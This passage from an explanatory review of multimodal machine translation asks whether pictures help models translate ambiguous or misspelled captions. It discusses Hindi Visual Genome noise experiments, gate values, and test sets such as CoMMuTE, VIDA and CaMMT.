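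Scores also differ greatly between the languages, which the averages do not show. In Hindi, the fine-tuned text-only model scores 56.72 on the challenge set but only 45.79 on the random test set. In Malayalam it scores 40.76 and 51.38, and in Bengali the two scores are close, at 47.78 and 50.08. The English captions and photographs are the same for all three languages, so the difficulty of the English cannot explain why the model scores about 11 points higher on the challenge set in Hindi and about 11 points lower in Malayalam.

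The cause must lie in the target languages and the reference translations. Malayalam references in the random test set average only 3.57 words, because Malayalam expresses in one word what English expresses in several. Many of these references have fewer than four words, so the four-word part of the BLEU score depends on the longer captions. The Hindi model scored 12 points higher on the challenge set even before fine-tuning. The ranking of the two sets by score is therefore weak evidence of how hard ambiguous words are to translate.

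### Do pictures help when the text is noisy?

Gain and colleagues write in their abstract that multimodal models slightly outperform text-only ones in noisy settings. They add that the marked region of the picture works best when noise is low, and the whole picture when noise is high. They conclude that pictures matter more as noise increases.

Their figures support this only in part. With low noise, selective attention on the marked region scores 0.87 points higher than the text-only model on the random test set. With high noise, selective attention on the whole picture scores 0.28 points higher. The other four averages for noisy captions on the random test set are 0.06 to 0.48 points below the text-only scores, and all six averages on the challenge set are also below them.

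The finding about regions and whole pictures depends on picking the best model at each noise level after seeing the results. Even if the models differed only by chance, one would still come first at each level, and it might not be the same one each time. The best model's advantage on the random test set also doesn't grow steadily with noise, as it is 0.10 points on clean captions, 0.87 with low noise and 0.28 with high noise.

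The results on the challenge set support the claim slightly better. The best multimodal model trails by 0.44 points on clean captions, 0.37 with low noise and 0.27 with high noise, so the gap narrows as noise increases, but only by 0.17 points.

### Random pictures, other image features and the gate

To test whether the small gains on the random test set came from what the pictures show, the researchers replaced the pictures with photographs chosen at random from the same collection. With low noise, selective attention on the marked region beat the text-only model by 0.89 points with random pictures and by 0.87 with the right ones, so the content of the photographs did not produce this gain.

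For high noise and whole pictures, they varied the pictures in fine-tuning and in testing separately.

| Pictures in fine-tuning | Pictures in testing | Test set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (text-only model) | none | 42.77 | 37.06 |
| right | right | 43.05 | 36.79 |
| right | random | 43.35 | 36.22 |
| right | none | 43.07 | 36.51 |
| random | random | 43.18 | 37.19 |
| random | none | 43.13 | 37.20 |

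Pictures lower the score on the challenge set, except in the models fine-tuned on random pictures, which beat the text-only model by 0.13 and 0.14 points. The model with the right pictures scores 0.27 points below the text-only model. When the researchers also removed the attention step and used random pictures throughout, they got the best score on the random test set, 43.48.

The model fine-tuned on the right pictures may have made some use of them. It scores 36.79 on the challenge set with the right pictures, 36.51 with none and 36.22 with random ones, which is the order one would expect if the pictures provided some information. On the random test set, however, it scores highest with random pictures.

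The size of the differences also calls for caution. The study reports two sets of scores for what appears to be the same setting, with the right pictures in fine-tuning and random ones in testing. The scores are 43.35 and 36.22 in one set and 43.07 and 36.49 in the other. If only the draw of random pictures differed, that alone moved the scores by nearly 0.3 points, as much as the advantage of the right pictures over the text-only model on the random test set.

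Gain and colleagues also tried image features from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, so its features should be closer to language than those of the Vision Transformer. With high noise, CLIP features gave 42.80 on the test set and 36.93 on the challenge set, compared with 42.67 and 36.24 for the Vision Transformer. The challenge set score was still 0.13 points below that of the text-only model.

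The gate values, λ, are the most direct evidence of how much the model uses the pictures. With high noise and whole pictures, the average λ was 0.000781 on the test set and 0.000742 on the challenge set. With random pictures, it was 0.000780 and 0.000738. If the text supplies the value 0.40 and the picture 0.90, a gate that weighted them equally would pass on 0.65, but with λ at 0.00078 the decoder receives 0.4004.

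The average could hide a few large values, but it is so low that λ can exceed one half for at most about one value in 640. The gate was also slightly more closed on the challenge set than on the random test set, whereas one would expect it to be more open there if it opened for ambiguous words.

Finally, two experienced annotators compared translations of 50 captions from Multi30K into Hindi and Bengali. The model translated each misspelled caption twice, once with its own picture and once with a random one.

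| Which translation was better? | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Right picture, much better | 12 | 10 |
| Right picture, slightly better | 4 | 2 |
| About the same | 15 | 25 |
| Random picture, slightly better | 6 | 2 |
| Random picture, much better | 13 | 11 |

In Hindi, random pictures won 19 times and the right pictures 16 times; in Bengali, the count was 13 to 12. The annotators called the overall quality poor, probably because of the heavy noise, so the comparison could easily miss a small benefit from the right pictures. The picture changed 35 of the 50 Hindi translations even though the gate was almost shut. When the source is badly misspelled, several translations probably have nearly equal probabilities, and a tiny change in the input can decide between them.

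### Is the picture a form of regularisation?

Gain and colleagues conclude that the pictures act as a regulariser, which is anything that makes training harder, for instance by adding random disturbances, and so keeps a model from memorising its training examples. A random picture can do this as well as the right one, which would explain why the model learned something useful from it. *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) mentions the same explanation for earlier multimodal systems, whose scores hardly changed when researchers replaced the pictures with random noise.

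The explanation fits the results with random pictures but is hard to reconcile with the gate values. If the picture has a weight of less than a thousandth, it can hardly disturb training either. The gate may have been more open early in training, but the published values come from the finished model. Ordinary variation between training runs would also explain the results, even if the pictures had no effect, and only repeated runs with different seeds could distinguish the two explanations.

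If regularisation is the cause, there are simpler ways to achieve it than adding photographs. The models already used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, but the researchers did not test whether a higher dropout rate would bring the same gain without photographs.

A more basic reason the models ignored the pictures is that the training captions seldom required them. In the same group's audit of the data, described earlier, none of the 50 training captions required its picture. If a model can translate nearly every training caption from the text alone, training does not push it to open the gate, so it does not learn to use the picture when a caption does require it.

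BLEU could also have hidden a real benefit from the pictures. Suppose that 6% of the challenge captions need the picture, as the audit suggested, that every translation has six words, and that a text-only model gets the third word wrong in exactly those captions. The errors then affect 1% of the single words, 2.4% of the two-word sequences, 4.5% of the three-word sequences and 6% of the four-word sequences. This lowers BLEU by about 3.5%, or 1.7 points for a system that scores 48.

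That is the most that using the pictures perfectly could add under these assumptions. A text-only model guesses some of the senses correctly, and if it got half of them right, the possible gain would be less than one point. The models in this study differ by about that much, so the BLEU scores alone cannot rule out that a model used the pictures well for a few captions. The scores and the gate values together make this unlikely for the models tested here.

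### Noise costs more on the ambiguous captions

The text-only model handles the clean challenge captions well without pictures, but not the misspelled ones. The table shows how many BLEU points it loses under high noise.

| Language | Test set: clean | Test set: high noise | Loss | Challenge set: clean | Challenge set: high noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 45.79 | 41.44 | 4.35 | 56.72 | 45.28 | 11.44 |
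| Bengali | 50.08 | 42.49 | 7.59 | 47.78 | 36.56 | 11.22 |
| Malayalam | 51.38 | 44.38 | 7.00 | 40.76 | 29.35 | 11.41 |
| Average | 49.08 | 42.77 | 6.31 | 48.42 | 37.06 | 11.36 |

Scores fall by about 6 points on the random test set and about 11 on the challenge set. Low noise already lowers them by 3.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. The drop on the challenge set is very similar in the three languages, although their scores on clean text differ by up to 16 points.

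Noise level, starting score and caption length do not explain why the challenge set loses more. The program changed about the same share of words in both sets. In Malayalam, the challenge set starts more than 10 points lower and still loses over 4 points more. Challenge captions are a little longer, averaging 5.85 English words against 4.92, but if errors hit a fixed share of the words at random, the share of broken word sequences should be about the same in short and long captions.

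Ambiguity is a plausible cause. In "a professional tennis court", damage to "tennis" can also spoil the translation of "court", whereas in a caption without an ambiguous word, damage to one word usually affects only the translation of that word.

The two sets also differ in how closely they resemble the training captions. The random test captions come from the same random draw as the training captions, so the model has probably seen the misspelled forms of their most common words many times during fine-tuning. The challenge captions were chosen for 19 particular words and may contain more unfamiliar words. Fine-tuning on clean captions raised the challenge score clearly less than the test score in Bengali and Malayalam, which is consistent with this difference, but in Hindi the two gains were nearly equal.

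Gain and colleagues did not count how often their models chose the wrong sense, so the extra loss could come from wrong senses or from other words in the captions. An experiment could separate these explanations by misspelling only the ambiguous word in some captions, only the word that settles its meaning in others, and only unrelated words in the rest. People would then check the translation of the ambiguous word instead of computing BLEU.

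Pictures did not repair the damage in these experiments. The loss also limits what one can infer from separate tests of noise and ambiguity. GPT-3.5 loses little from typing errors in Flores-200, and good models resolve most of the ambiguous words in ContraWSD, but one cannot tell from either result how such a model translates "tnnis curt".

### The 2025 competition

The same research group entered an improved version of its system in the 2025 competition at the Workshop on Asian Translation. In *Does Vision Still Help?*, Kumar, Gain and colleagues (2025) kept IndicTrans and selective attention, and added Odia as a fourth language. They also used CLIP to measure how similar the whole picture and the marked region are to each caption, and the system passes on the more similar one.

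The text-only version averaged 52.60 BLEU on the test set and 49.83 on the challenge set, compared with 51.95 and 49.43 for the version with pictures. The text-only version scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Hindi on the challenge set. The next table compares both versions' challenge set scores with those of a text-only system from another team, OdiaGenAI, which fine-tuned the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model and added 100,000 sentence pairs from a larger collection.

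| Language | Kumar and colleagues, text-only | Kumar and colleagues, with pictures | OdiaGenAI, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 56.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| Bengali | 47.5 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Malayalam | 40.3 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Odia | 55.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 |

These scores agree with Parida and Bojar's overall finding that text-only systems generally did better, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the three teams, only Kumar and colleagues submitted translations made with pictures, so the competition tested just one multimodal design, closely related to the one in the noise study.

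The examples in Kumar and colleagues' paper suggest that pictures changed the wording more often than the word sense. For "player running on court", the text-only version and the version with the picture both translated "court" as the borrowed Hindi word *kort*, which suits a sports court. The text-only version mistranslated "running" as walking, while the version with the picture got it right. Kumar and colleagues write that the major improvements were generally grammatical.

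In both studies from this group, the multimodal model is an existing translation model with image features added, fine-tuned on a small set of captions. Newer language models are pretrained on very large numbers of images and texts, and they may use photographs better.

### Studies from 2026

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, tested such a model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, by having it translate clean English captions into Chinese with and without the picture. They sorted 344 test captions into three groups by whether the caption contains an ambiguity and, if so, whether the text settles it. The table gives COMET scores, with the model's parameters and instructions the same in both columns.

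| Captions | Number | Text-only | With picture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 | 0.32 |
| Text settles the ambiguity | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 | 0.14 |
| Picture needed | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 | 4.06 |
| All | 344 | 85.75 | 87.79 | 2.04 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the captions that need the picture. For "The dummies need to be cleaned", the text-only translation uses the word for mannequins, but the picture shows babies' dummies, and the model translates the word correctly when given the picture.

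The average gain of 2.04 points depends on the share of captions that need the picture, which is 47% in this test set. If only 6% did, with the same gain in each group, the average gain would be about 0.5 points. A model that uses pictures well could therefore appear to benefit little from them on a set like the Hindi Visual Genome challenge set. This does not explain the results of Gain and colleagues, where the gates were nearly closed, but a small average gain alone does not prove that a model ignores its pictures.

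The labels are imperfect. Language models assigned most of them, and two students who checked all the candidates agreed on 77% of them before discussing the rest. The researchers kept a caption in the last group only if another program found that the picture clearly favoured one meaning, so the gain of 4 points applies to unusually informative pictures.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small program to decide from the English text alone whether to use the picture. It sent 46% of the captions to the model with pictures and reached a COMET score of 87.47, close to the 87.79 from using every picture. They also tested a simpler rule, which uses the picture whenever the caption contains a word from a list of ambiguous words. This rule used the picture for 69% of the captions whose text settles the ambiguity but for only 48% of those that need the picture. The result confirms in another language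 pair that the presence of an ambiguous word is a poor guide to whether a caption needs its picture.

In *Towards Visually-Guided Movie Subtitle Translation for Indic Languages*, Chintada, Singh and Ekbal (2026) translated 9,143 English subtitles from five films, including *Titanic* and *Skyfall*, into up to five Indian languages with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The subtitles are about as short as the captions. A small vision model described one frame per second in words, and another language model condensed the descriptions into a summary for the translator, which received no images. The summary covered either the five minutes around the subtitle or only the gap since the previous subtitle.

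The table gives the change in COMET compared with translation from the text alone, when every subtitle came with a summary.

| Language | Five-minute summary | Summary of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | −1.6% | +0.3% |
| Telugu | −1.6% | −1.7% |
| Tamil | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Kannada | −5.1% | −4.9% |

Only Tamil clearly benefits. Chintada and colleagues blame the lack of clear gains in the other languages on subtitles that are out of sync with the film, so that the summary describes the wrong scene. They estimate that fewer than 15% of the subtitles need the film for translation.

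They also tested using the summary only where it was needed. They replaced the 30% of text-only subtitle translations that had the lowest COMET scores with translations made from summaries. The average score rose by 2.3% to 5.9%, depending on the language and the type of summary. In a small test with 30 examples each for Telugu and Hindi, human ratings rose from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5.

This gain probably overstates the value of the film. A translation is among the worst 30% partly because of an unlucky choice of words, so a second attempt will often score higher even without new information. The researchers did not try replacing the worst translations with a second text-only attempt or with translations based on summaries of random scenes. Either comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the film, as the random photographs did in the study of noisy captions.

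Neither of these studies misspells the source text, and none of the newer studies described here combines ambiguity, noise and pictures, so it is still unclear whether a recent multimodal language model would use a photograph to read "tnnis curt". *Towards Improving Multimodal Machine Translation with LLMs* at least provides a stricter test of whether systems use the picture. Its test set, IndicCoMMuTE, is a version in two Indian languages of an existing set whose English sentences need their pictures to be translated correctly. The paper reports results for several open multimodal models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and for a strong text-only system.

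## CoMMuTE and VIDA: sentences that cannot be translated correctly without a picture

*Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoMMuTE, a set of English sentences that each leave the meaning of one word open. Models choose between translations, and every text-only model scores 50% by design, so a clearly higher score means that a model used the pictures. IndicCoMMuTE is a version of this set. VIDA, a 2026 set larger than CoMMuTE, also contains sentences selected because they need a picture, but models have to write the translations themselves.

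### One sentence, two pictures, two translations

The CoMMuTE sentence "We'll have to get rid of that mole" comes with two pictures, one of the animal and one of a spot on someone's skin. It also has two French translations, *Il va falloir se débarrasser de cette taupe* for the animal and *Il va falloir enlever ce grain de beauté* for the spot. The tester gives the model the sentence with one picture and measures its perplexity on each translation, then repeats this with the other picture.

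Perplexity is another way of writing the contrastive score used with ContraWSD, which is the average log probability per word piece:

perplexity = e^(−score)

A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the translation a higher probability. The model passes a comparison if the translation that fits the picture has the lower perplexity. Each sentence gives two comparisons, and the model's accuracy is the share of comparisons that it passes. The table shows invented perplexities for two models.

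| Model | Picture | *taupe* (animal) | *grain de beauté* (spot) | Preferred translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | animal | 4.0 | 5.0 | animal, right |
| Text-only | spot | 4.0 | 5.0 | animal, wrong |
| Multimodal | animal | 3.0 | 6.0 | animal, right |
| Multimodal | spot | 4.2 | 4.5 | animal, wrong |

The text-only model receives the same input with both pictures, so its perplexities for the two translations don't change. It prefers the same translation each time, which is right for one picture and wrong for the other. Its accuracy over the whole set is therefore exactly 50%, no matter how much it knows about English. Always guessing the more common sense would help on ordinary captions, but it doesn't help here. Accuracy could differ from 50% only if two translations had exactly the same perplexity, which practically never happens.

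Futeral and colleagues wrote most of the 155 sentences and took 29 from an earlier test. Each is built around a different ambiguous word. The picture has to rule out one of the word's meanings but doesn't have to illustrate the whole sentence. Native speakers translated the sentences into French, German and Czech. For *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation*, Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2024) had professional translators add Arabic, Russian and Chinese. An early version had only 50 sentences, and *The Case for Evaluating Multimodal Translation Models on Text Datasets* (2024) still describes that version, so not all published scores are comparable.

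### What an accuracy above 50% means

Because 50% is the floor, the accuracy figures look better than they are. Let *a* be the accuracy, *b* the share of sentences that a model gets right with both pictures, and *n* the share that it gets wrong with both. In the remaining sentences it gets one of the two right, so

*a* = *b* + ½(1 − *b* − *n*), and therefore *b* − *n* = 2*a* − 1

A model with an accuracy of 67% may choose the right translation for both pictures in as few as 34% of the sentences.

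| Year | Model | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gated Fusion, trained only on picture captions | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 2022 | VGAMT, by Futeral and colleagues | 67.1% | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| 2024 | ZeroMMT, largest version, by the same group | 65.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| 2024 | OpenFlamingo, a general multimodal model | 68.5% | 63.7% | 59.1% |

Gated Fusion is a small network trained on Multi30K, the collection of captions that Elliott also used. It combines text and picture with a gate, much as the models of Gain and colleagues do, and is as accurate on CoMMuTE as a text-only model.

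VGAMT is a strong text-only translation model with small added modules for pictures. Futeral and colleagues trained it to translate captions and to use the picture to guess hidden words in English captions, with about a quarter of the words hidden. When they left out the guessing task, accuracy in French fell from 67.1% to 52.0%, but BLEU on an ordinary set of captions hardly changed, at 67.2 with the task and 67.7 without it. This supports the explanation that the gates in the study of noisy captions stayed nearly closed because the training captions rarely required their pictures.

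Later general models start out much better. *TowerVision* (2025) reports accuracies of 69% to 77% on CoMMuTE for Aya Vision, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere. In *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2026), Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and then fine-tuned it on Multi30K in several ways. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's results for English to German.

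| Fine-tuning | BLEU, ordinary captions | CoMMuTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 75.3% |
| Standard | 39.0 | 69.3% |
| Random source words left out | 38.6 | 76.0% |
| Extra weight on words that depend on the picture | 38.4 | 77.2% |

Standard fine-tuning raised BLEU by four points and lowered accuracy by six, so someone who looked only at BLEU would choose the model that uses pictures least. Two other models, including a smaller Qwen3-VL, also lost two to three points of accuracy with standard fine-tuning. For the method in the last row, Mąka and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of the reference translation when the model was given the right picture, no picture or a random one. If the right picture made a piece much more probable, a mistake on it counted nine times as much in training.

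### Does the picture move the probabilities at all?

The multimodal model in the invented example is 50% accurate, like the text-only one, but the pictures clearly affect it. *Taupe* is more probable with the animal picture (3.0 against 4.2), and *grain de beauté* is more probable with the picture of the spot (4.5 against 6.0). The change is too small to overcome the model's preference for the animal.

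Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2024) designed a score for this effect in *Assessing the Role of Imagery in Multimodal Machine Translation*. They keep the translation fixed, swap the pictures, and check whether the right picture gives the lower perplexity. They also count how often a model passes both comparisons for the same sentence. The table shows their results for English to French, with a simplified VGAMT.

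| Model | Picks the right translation | Both times | Lower perplexity with the right picture | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAMT | 63% | 26% | 81% | 66% |
| CLIPTrans | 51% | 3% | 58% | 22% |
| Gated Fusion | 50% | 2% | 51% | 11% |

The picture shifts VGAMT's preference toward the right translation in 81% of cases, but the model picks the right translation in only 63%. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues think the model's preference from the text is too strong for the picture to overturn. They also tested whether perplexity treats translations of different lengths unfairly and whether the model's probabilities are badly scaled, but correcting for these did not raise accuracy.

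They also collected four more pictures for each meaning and chose, for each sentence, the pair that suited the model best. With these pictures, VGAMT reached 96% on the new score, but its accuracy rose only to 67%. The 96% is inflated because the researchers chose the pictures after seeing the model's results. With the least suitable pairs, the score was 59%, so a result on CoMMuTE depends partly on which photographs its builders happened to find.

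The new score is useful to model developers because it can show that a model has picked up information from the picture without using it in the translation. Users see only the translation, so ordinary accuracy is a better guide for them.

### DeDiT: looking for the ambiguity first

Calculating perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic don't publish for their models. In *Detect, Disambiguate, and Translate*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model write its own translation and counted it as right if it was more similar to the correct CoMMuTE translation than to the wrong one.

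This is closer to normal use, but the mole sentence shows a weakness. Its two French translations also use different verbs for "get rid of", so a model that correctly writes *grain de beauté* for the picture of the spot but chooses the verb *se débarrasser* produces a sentence that partly matches the wrong translation.

Their method, DeDiT, is a three-step prompt. The model first names any word that the sentence leaves ambiguous for the target language, then uses the picture to settle its meaning, and finally translates. If it finds no such word, it skips the second step. Liu and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

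| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arabic | Czech | German | French | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and picture, plain request | 76.6% | 78.1% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| DeDiT request | 78.1% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 93.6% | 85.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that DeDiT beats ZeroMMT by 25 points. Claude accounts for 22 of those points with the plain request, and the three steps add about three. The comparison with older systems is also rough, because their table probably mixes two ways of scoring. Its accuracies for VGAMT are identical to ones that Futeral and colleagues had published using perplexity.

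On the ordinary captions of Multi30K, Claude's average BLEU score was 41.7 from the text alone, 39.2 with the picture and a plain request, and 42.7 with DeDiT. A picture that a model doesn't need can evidently make its translation worse, or at least move it further from the wording of the reference. The step that looks for ambiguity is unreliable, though. On a separate collection of ambiguous words, Claude identified them correctly in 70% of cases for German and 73% for French.

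### How VIDA selects its captions

Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) wanted a test in which models translate freely and the ambiguity is not limited to single words. Their set, *VIDA*, has 2,500 English captions with pictures and Chinese translations. Most come from 3AM, an earlier collection of captions chosen for their ambiguous words, which nevertheless includes many that the text settles, such as "A lot of rolls of toilet paper". Pan and colleagues reduced 26,452 candidates in four steps:

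1. GPT-4o removed captions that did not match their pictures, which left 14,993.
2. Two language models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, each read the caption without the picture. Only the 2,500 captions that both judged ambiguous remained.
3. GPT-4o received the caption, the picture and notes on the ambiguity, and wrote a Chinese translation.
4. Two native speakers of Chinese checked every translation against the picture and rewrote it where necessary.

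The result has three parts. The largest consists of 1,932 captions with ambiguous words, on average 1.8 per caption. Another 312 captions are ambiguous as a whole, such as one with the idiom "got a green thumb", where the picture shows a woman gardening. In the remaining 256, a general noun such as "object" stands for something in the picture, such as a paddle. Pan and colleagues call these collective nouns.

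VIDA scores translations with Qwen3-8B, a small language model fine-tuned to judge one marked expression at a time. The model receives the caption, the translation, the marked expression, its intended meaning and a reference translation, and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect". A translation passes only if every marked expression in it is correct. Because the model is trained to judge meaning, it can accept synonyms that a word list would miss. Such missed synonyms were a problem for DiBiMT.

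### What the filter and the judge may bias

The decision that a caption needs its picture depends on two language models. Human checkers corrected the translations but removed no captions, and their three criteria covered only the translation, not whether the caption was ambiguous. A caption therefore stays in the set if both models label it ambiguous, even if an attentive reader would find only one meaning. It drops out if either model misses the less obvious meaning, although such captions may be the most interesting. The models usually agreed, with DeepSeek-V3 confirming 94% of the captions that Qwen-Max had labelled ambiguous and Qwen-Max confirming 88% of those that DeepSeek-V3 had. But they could still make the same mistakes.

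The judge is better supported. On 500 items, it agreed with human experts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A second judge, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, passed 47.7% of one model's caption translations, while the first passed 46.1%. This makes it unlikely that the Qwen judge strongly favours Qwen translations. Both judges could still share a bias from the data, because they compare each translation with an intended meaning that GPT-4o and the checkers had settled on.

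In VIDA's collective-noun examples, if the caption has "object" and the picture shows a paddle, the literal Chinese word for "object" is marked wrong and the expected translation is the word for a paddle. Many translators would keep the general word, because the English writer chose it. Gain and colleagues similarly argued that a translator should not add a colour that only the photograph shows. A low score on these captions may therefore reflect a different view of translation more than an inability to identify the paddle.

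### Results on VIDA

Pan and colleagues used 1,352 of the word-level captions for training and the other 1,148 for testing. The table gives the percentage of captions in which two of the stronger open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, resolved every marked ambiguity.

| Captions and picture | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All, right picture | 46.5% | 44.5% |
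| Ambiguous words only | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Ambiguous sentences only | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Collective nouns only | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| All, no picture | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| All, random picture | 36.1% | 34.4% |

Both models fail on more than half of the captions, and neither passes more than 16% of those that test collective nouns. Excluding those 256, Qwen3.5 passes about 56% of the captions.

The scores without a picture are surprisingly high for captions that are supposed to need one. Qwen3.5 passes 38.1%, and the picture adds only about eight points. VIDA has one picture per caption, so a model that guesses the more common meaning is right whenever the picture shows it, whereas CoMMuTE pairs every sentence with two pictures, so a guess is right exactly half of the time. Some VIDA captions may also be clear from the text alone. The published results can't separate these two explanations, but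 asking people to translate the captions without the pictures could. On the ambiguous sentences, removing the picture lowers Qwen3.5's score much more, from 57.1% to 35.6%.

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned InternVL3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. In standard fine-tuning, it learned to produce the reference translation directly. In the reasoning version, it learned to write out six steps first: describe the picture, draft a translation, look for expressions that are still ambiguous, check them against the picture, revise only those, and repeat if necessary.

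| InternVL3-8B | BLEU | COMET | All marked ambiguities resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.0 | 84.5 | 39.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 49.2 | 85.6 | 43.8% |
| Reasoning-based fine-tuning | 47.6 | 85.9 | 48.8% |

BLEU ranks the reasoning model last, below the model before fine-tuning, although it resolves the most ambiguities. COMET ranks the three models correctly, but it puts the reasoning model 0.3 points ahead of the standard one, compared with a 5-point lead in disambiguation. Roughly three quarters of the disambiguation lead comes from collective nouns, where the standard model resolved 14.9% of captions and the reasoning model 32.6%. On ambiguous words, the kind both models were trained on, the difference was about one point.

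Reasoning also caused errors. Across InternVL3-8B and a similar Qwen model, Pan and colleagues found a total of 126 captions with ambiguous words that the standard version translated correctly and the reasoning version did not. In 109 of them, the reasoning version started with the right interpretation but rejected it while reasoning.

### Cultural terms

A picture can also supply the name of something that a caption only describes. Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2025) tested this with *CaMMT*, a set of 5,817 pictures with captions in English and a regional language, covering 19 languages and 23 regions. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the captions by turning existing quiz questions about the pictures into statements, which native speakers corrected.

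For 1,550 captions with a culturally specific term, the native speakers wrote two English versions. One keeps the term, such as the Mexican *tianguis*, and the other replaces it with a familiar one, here "flea market". Villa-Cueva and colleagues then had models translate the familiar version back into the regional language and checked whether the original term reappeared.

| Model | Term recovered, text only | Term recovered, with picture |
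|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 20.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 44.1% |

Adding a picture helps a little, but the differences between models are much larger. Gemini recovers more terms without a picture than Qwen does with one, presumably because it has learned more about the languages and cultures and can infer the term from the rest of the caption. When the English caption already contains the term, a picture makes the models slightly less likely to keep it.

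Native speakers also compared translations made with and without pictures, not knowing which was which. In 85 of 126 combinations of model, language and direction, they preferred the translations made with pictures more often, and in 37 they preferred the text-only ones. Pictures helped most clearly with ambiguous words in translation into English, where the speakers preferred the translation made with the picture 432 times and the text-only one 174 times. The average chrF++ scores differed by at most 2.5 points. Only one native speaker per region took part, so the results for individual languages are uncertain.

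The same study had models translate CoMMuTE freely with and without the pictures. With the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash's BLEU score rose from 43.1 to 55.2 in French and from 42.6 to 49.9 in German. Even BLEU can measure the benefit of pictures when every sentence in the set needs one.

### What the picture shows, or just that there is one

A model might translate differently when it gets a picture just because its input has changed. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026) tested six models with four kinds of input: no picture, the right picture, a random picture, and a picture of the wrong meaning. CoMMuTE already includes pictures of the wrong meaning, since each sentence has two pictures, one for each meaning.

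They scored the translations with chrF, which is chrF++ without whole-word matching, and averaged the scores over five languages. Compared with no picture, all six models gained between 2.1 and 5.8 points with the right picture and lost points with a picture of the wrong meaning. Random pictures changed the scores of four models by no more than about a point. The gains therefore come from what the pictures show, a much clearer result than Elliott, or Gain and colleagues, got from random pictures with older systems.

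The two exceptions were commercial models. With random pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9.2, more than the 6.4 Gemini lost with pictures of the wrong meaning. To see whether Gemini was choosing wrong senses, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova subtracted each translation's chrF score against the wrong reference from its score against the right one. With random pictures the difference stayed near zero, so Gemini did not systematically favour either meaning. The irrelevant pictures must have made the translations worse in some other way.

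They repeated the test with the Russian and Chinese captions from CaMMT whose English version has the familiar term. The right picture slightly lowered the Russian scores of every model except GPT-4o, and the results for Chinese were mixed. Random pictures did more harm than on CoMMuTE, lowering Claude's score by 17.1 points in Russian and Gemini's by 27.1 in Chinese. These samples have only 57 and 44 captions, and the researchers ran each test once, so small differences mean little, but losses this large are hard to explain by chance.

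A model's score on CoMMuTE therefore does not predict how well the model will translate with other kinds of pictures. A company that attaches images to text automatically must also expect some irrelevant ones, which CoMMuTE and VIDA do not contain when used in the normal way.

### How often does a translation need a picture?

CoMMuTE and VIDA test how a model translates sentences when the text alone is not enough. They don't measure how often such sentences occur, because their builders collected them on purpose. The same applies to the English-to-Chinese data of Wang and colleagues. In their full collection, 1,242 of 3,053 captions need the picture, but they drew the collection from VIDA, 3AM and CoMMuTE, and they describe real need for a picture as sparse.

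Few researchers have estimated the frequency, and nearly all of the estimates concern captions.

| Material | Share that needs the picture | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Multi30K, 2016 test set, English to French | 2.1% (21 captions) | Futeral and colleagues, by hand |
| Multi30K, 2017 test set | 2.0% (20) | the same |
| Ambiguous COCO, captions with ambiguous verbs | 1.3% (6) | the same |
| Hindi Visual Genome, 50 random test captions | 0% | annotators for Gain and colleagues |
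| Hindi Visual Genome, 50 challenge captions | 6% (3) | the same |
| Visual Genome training captions, four Indian languages | about 4.5% | a language model, in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions* |
| Film subtitles | under 15% | estimate by Chintada and colleagues |
| Captions from 3AM and a smaller set, after removal of mismatched pictures | 17% | two language models, for VIDA |

For the first three rows, Futeral and colleagues looked up all nouns and verbs in WordNet and counted a caption only if several meanings fitted the text and the picture showed which one was right. In "Four bikers are racing on a course with a crowd in the background", for example, the bikers could be on bicycles or motorcycles, and French has a different word for each. The builders of Ambiguous COCO chose its captions for their ambiguous verbs, but the picture was needed in only six.

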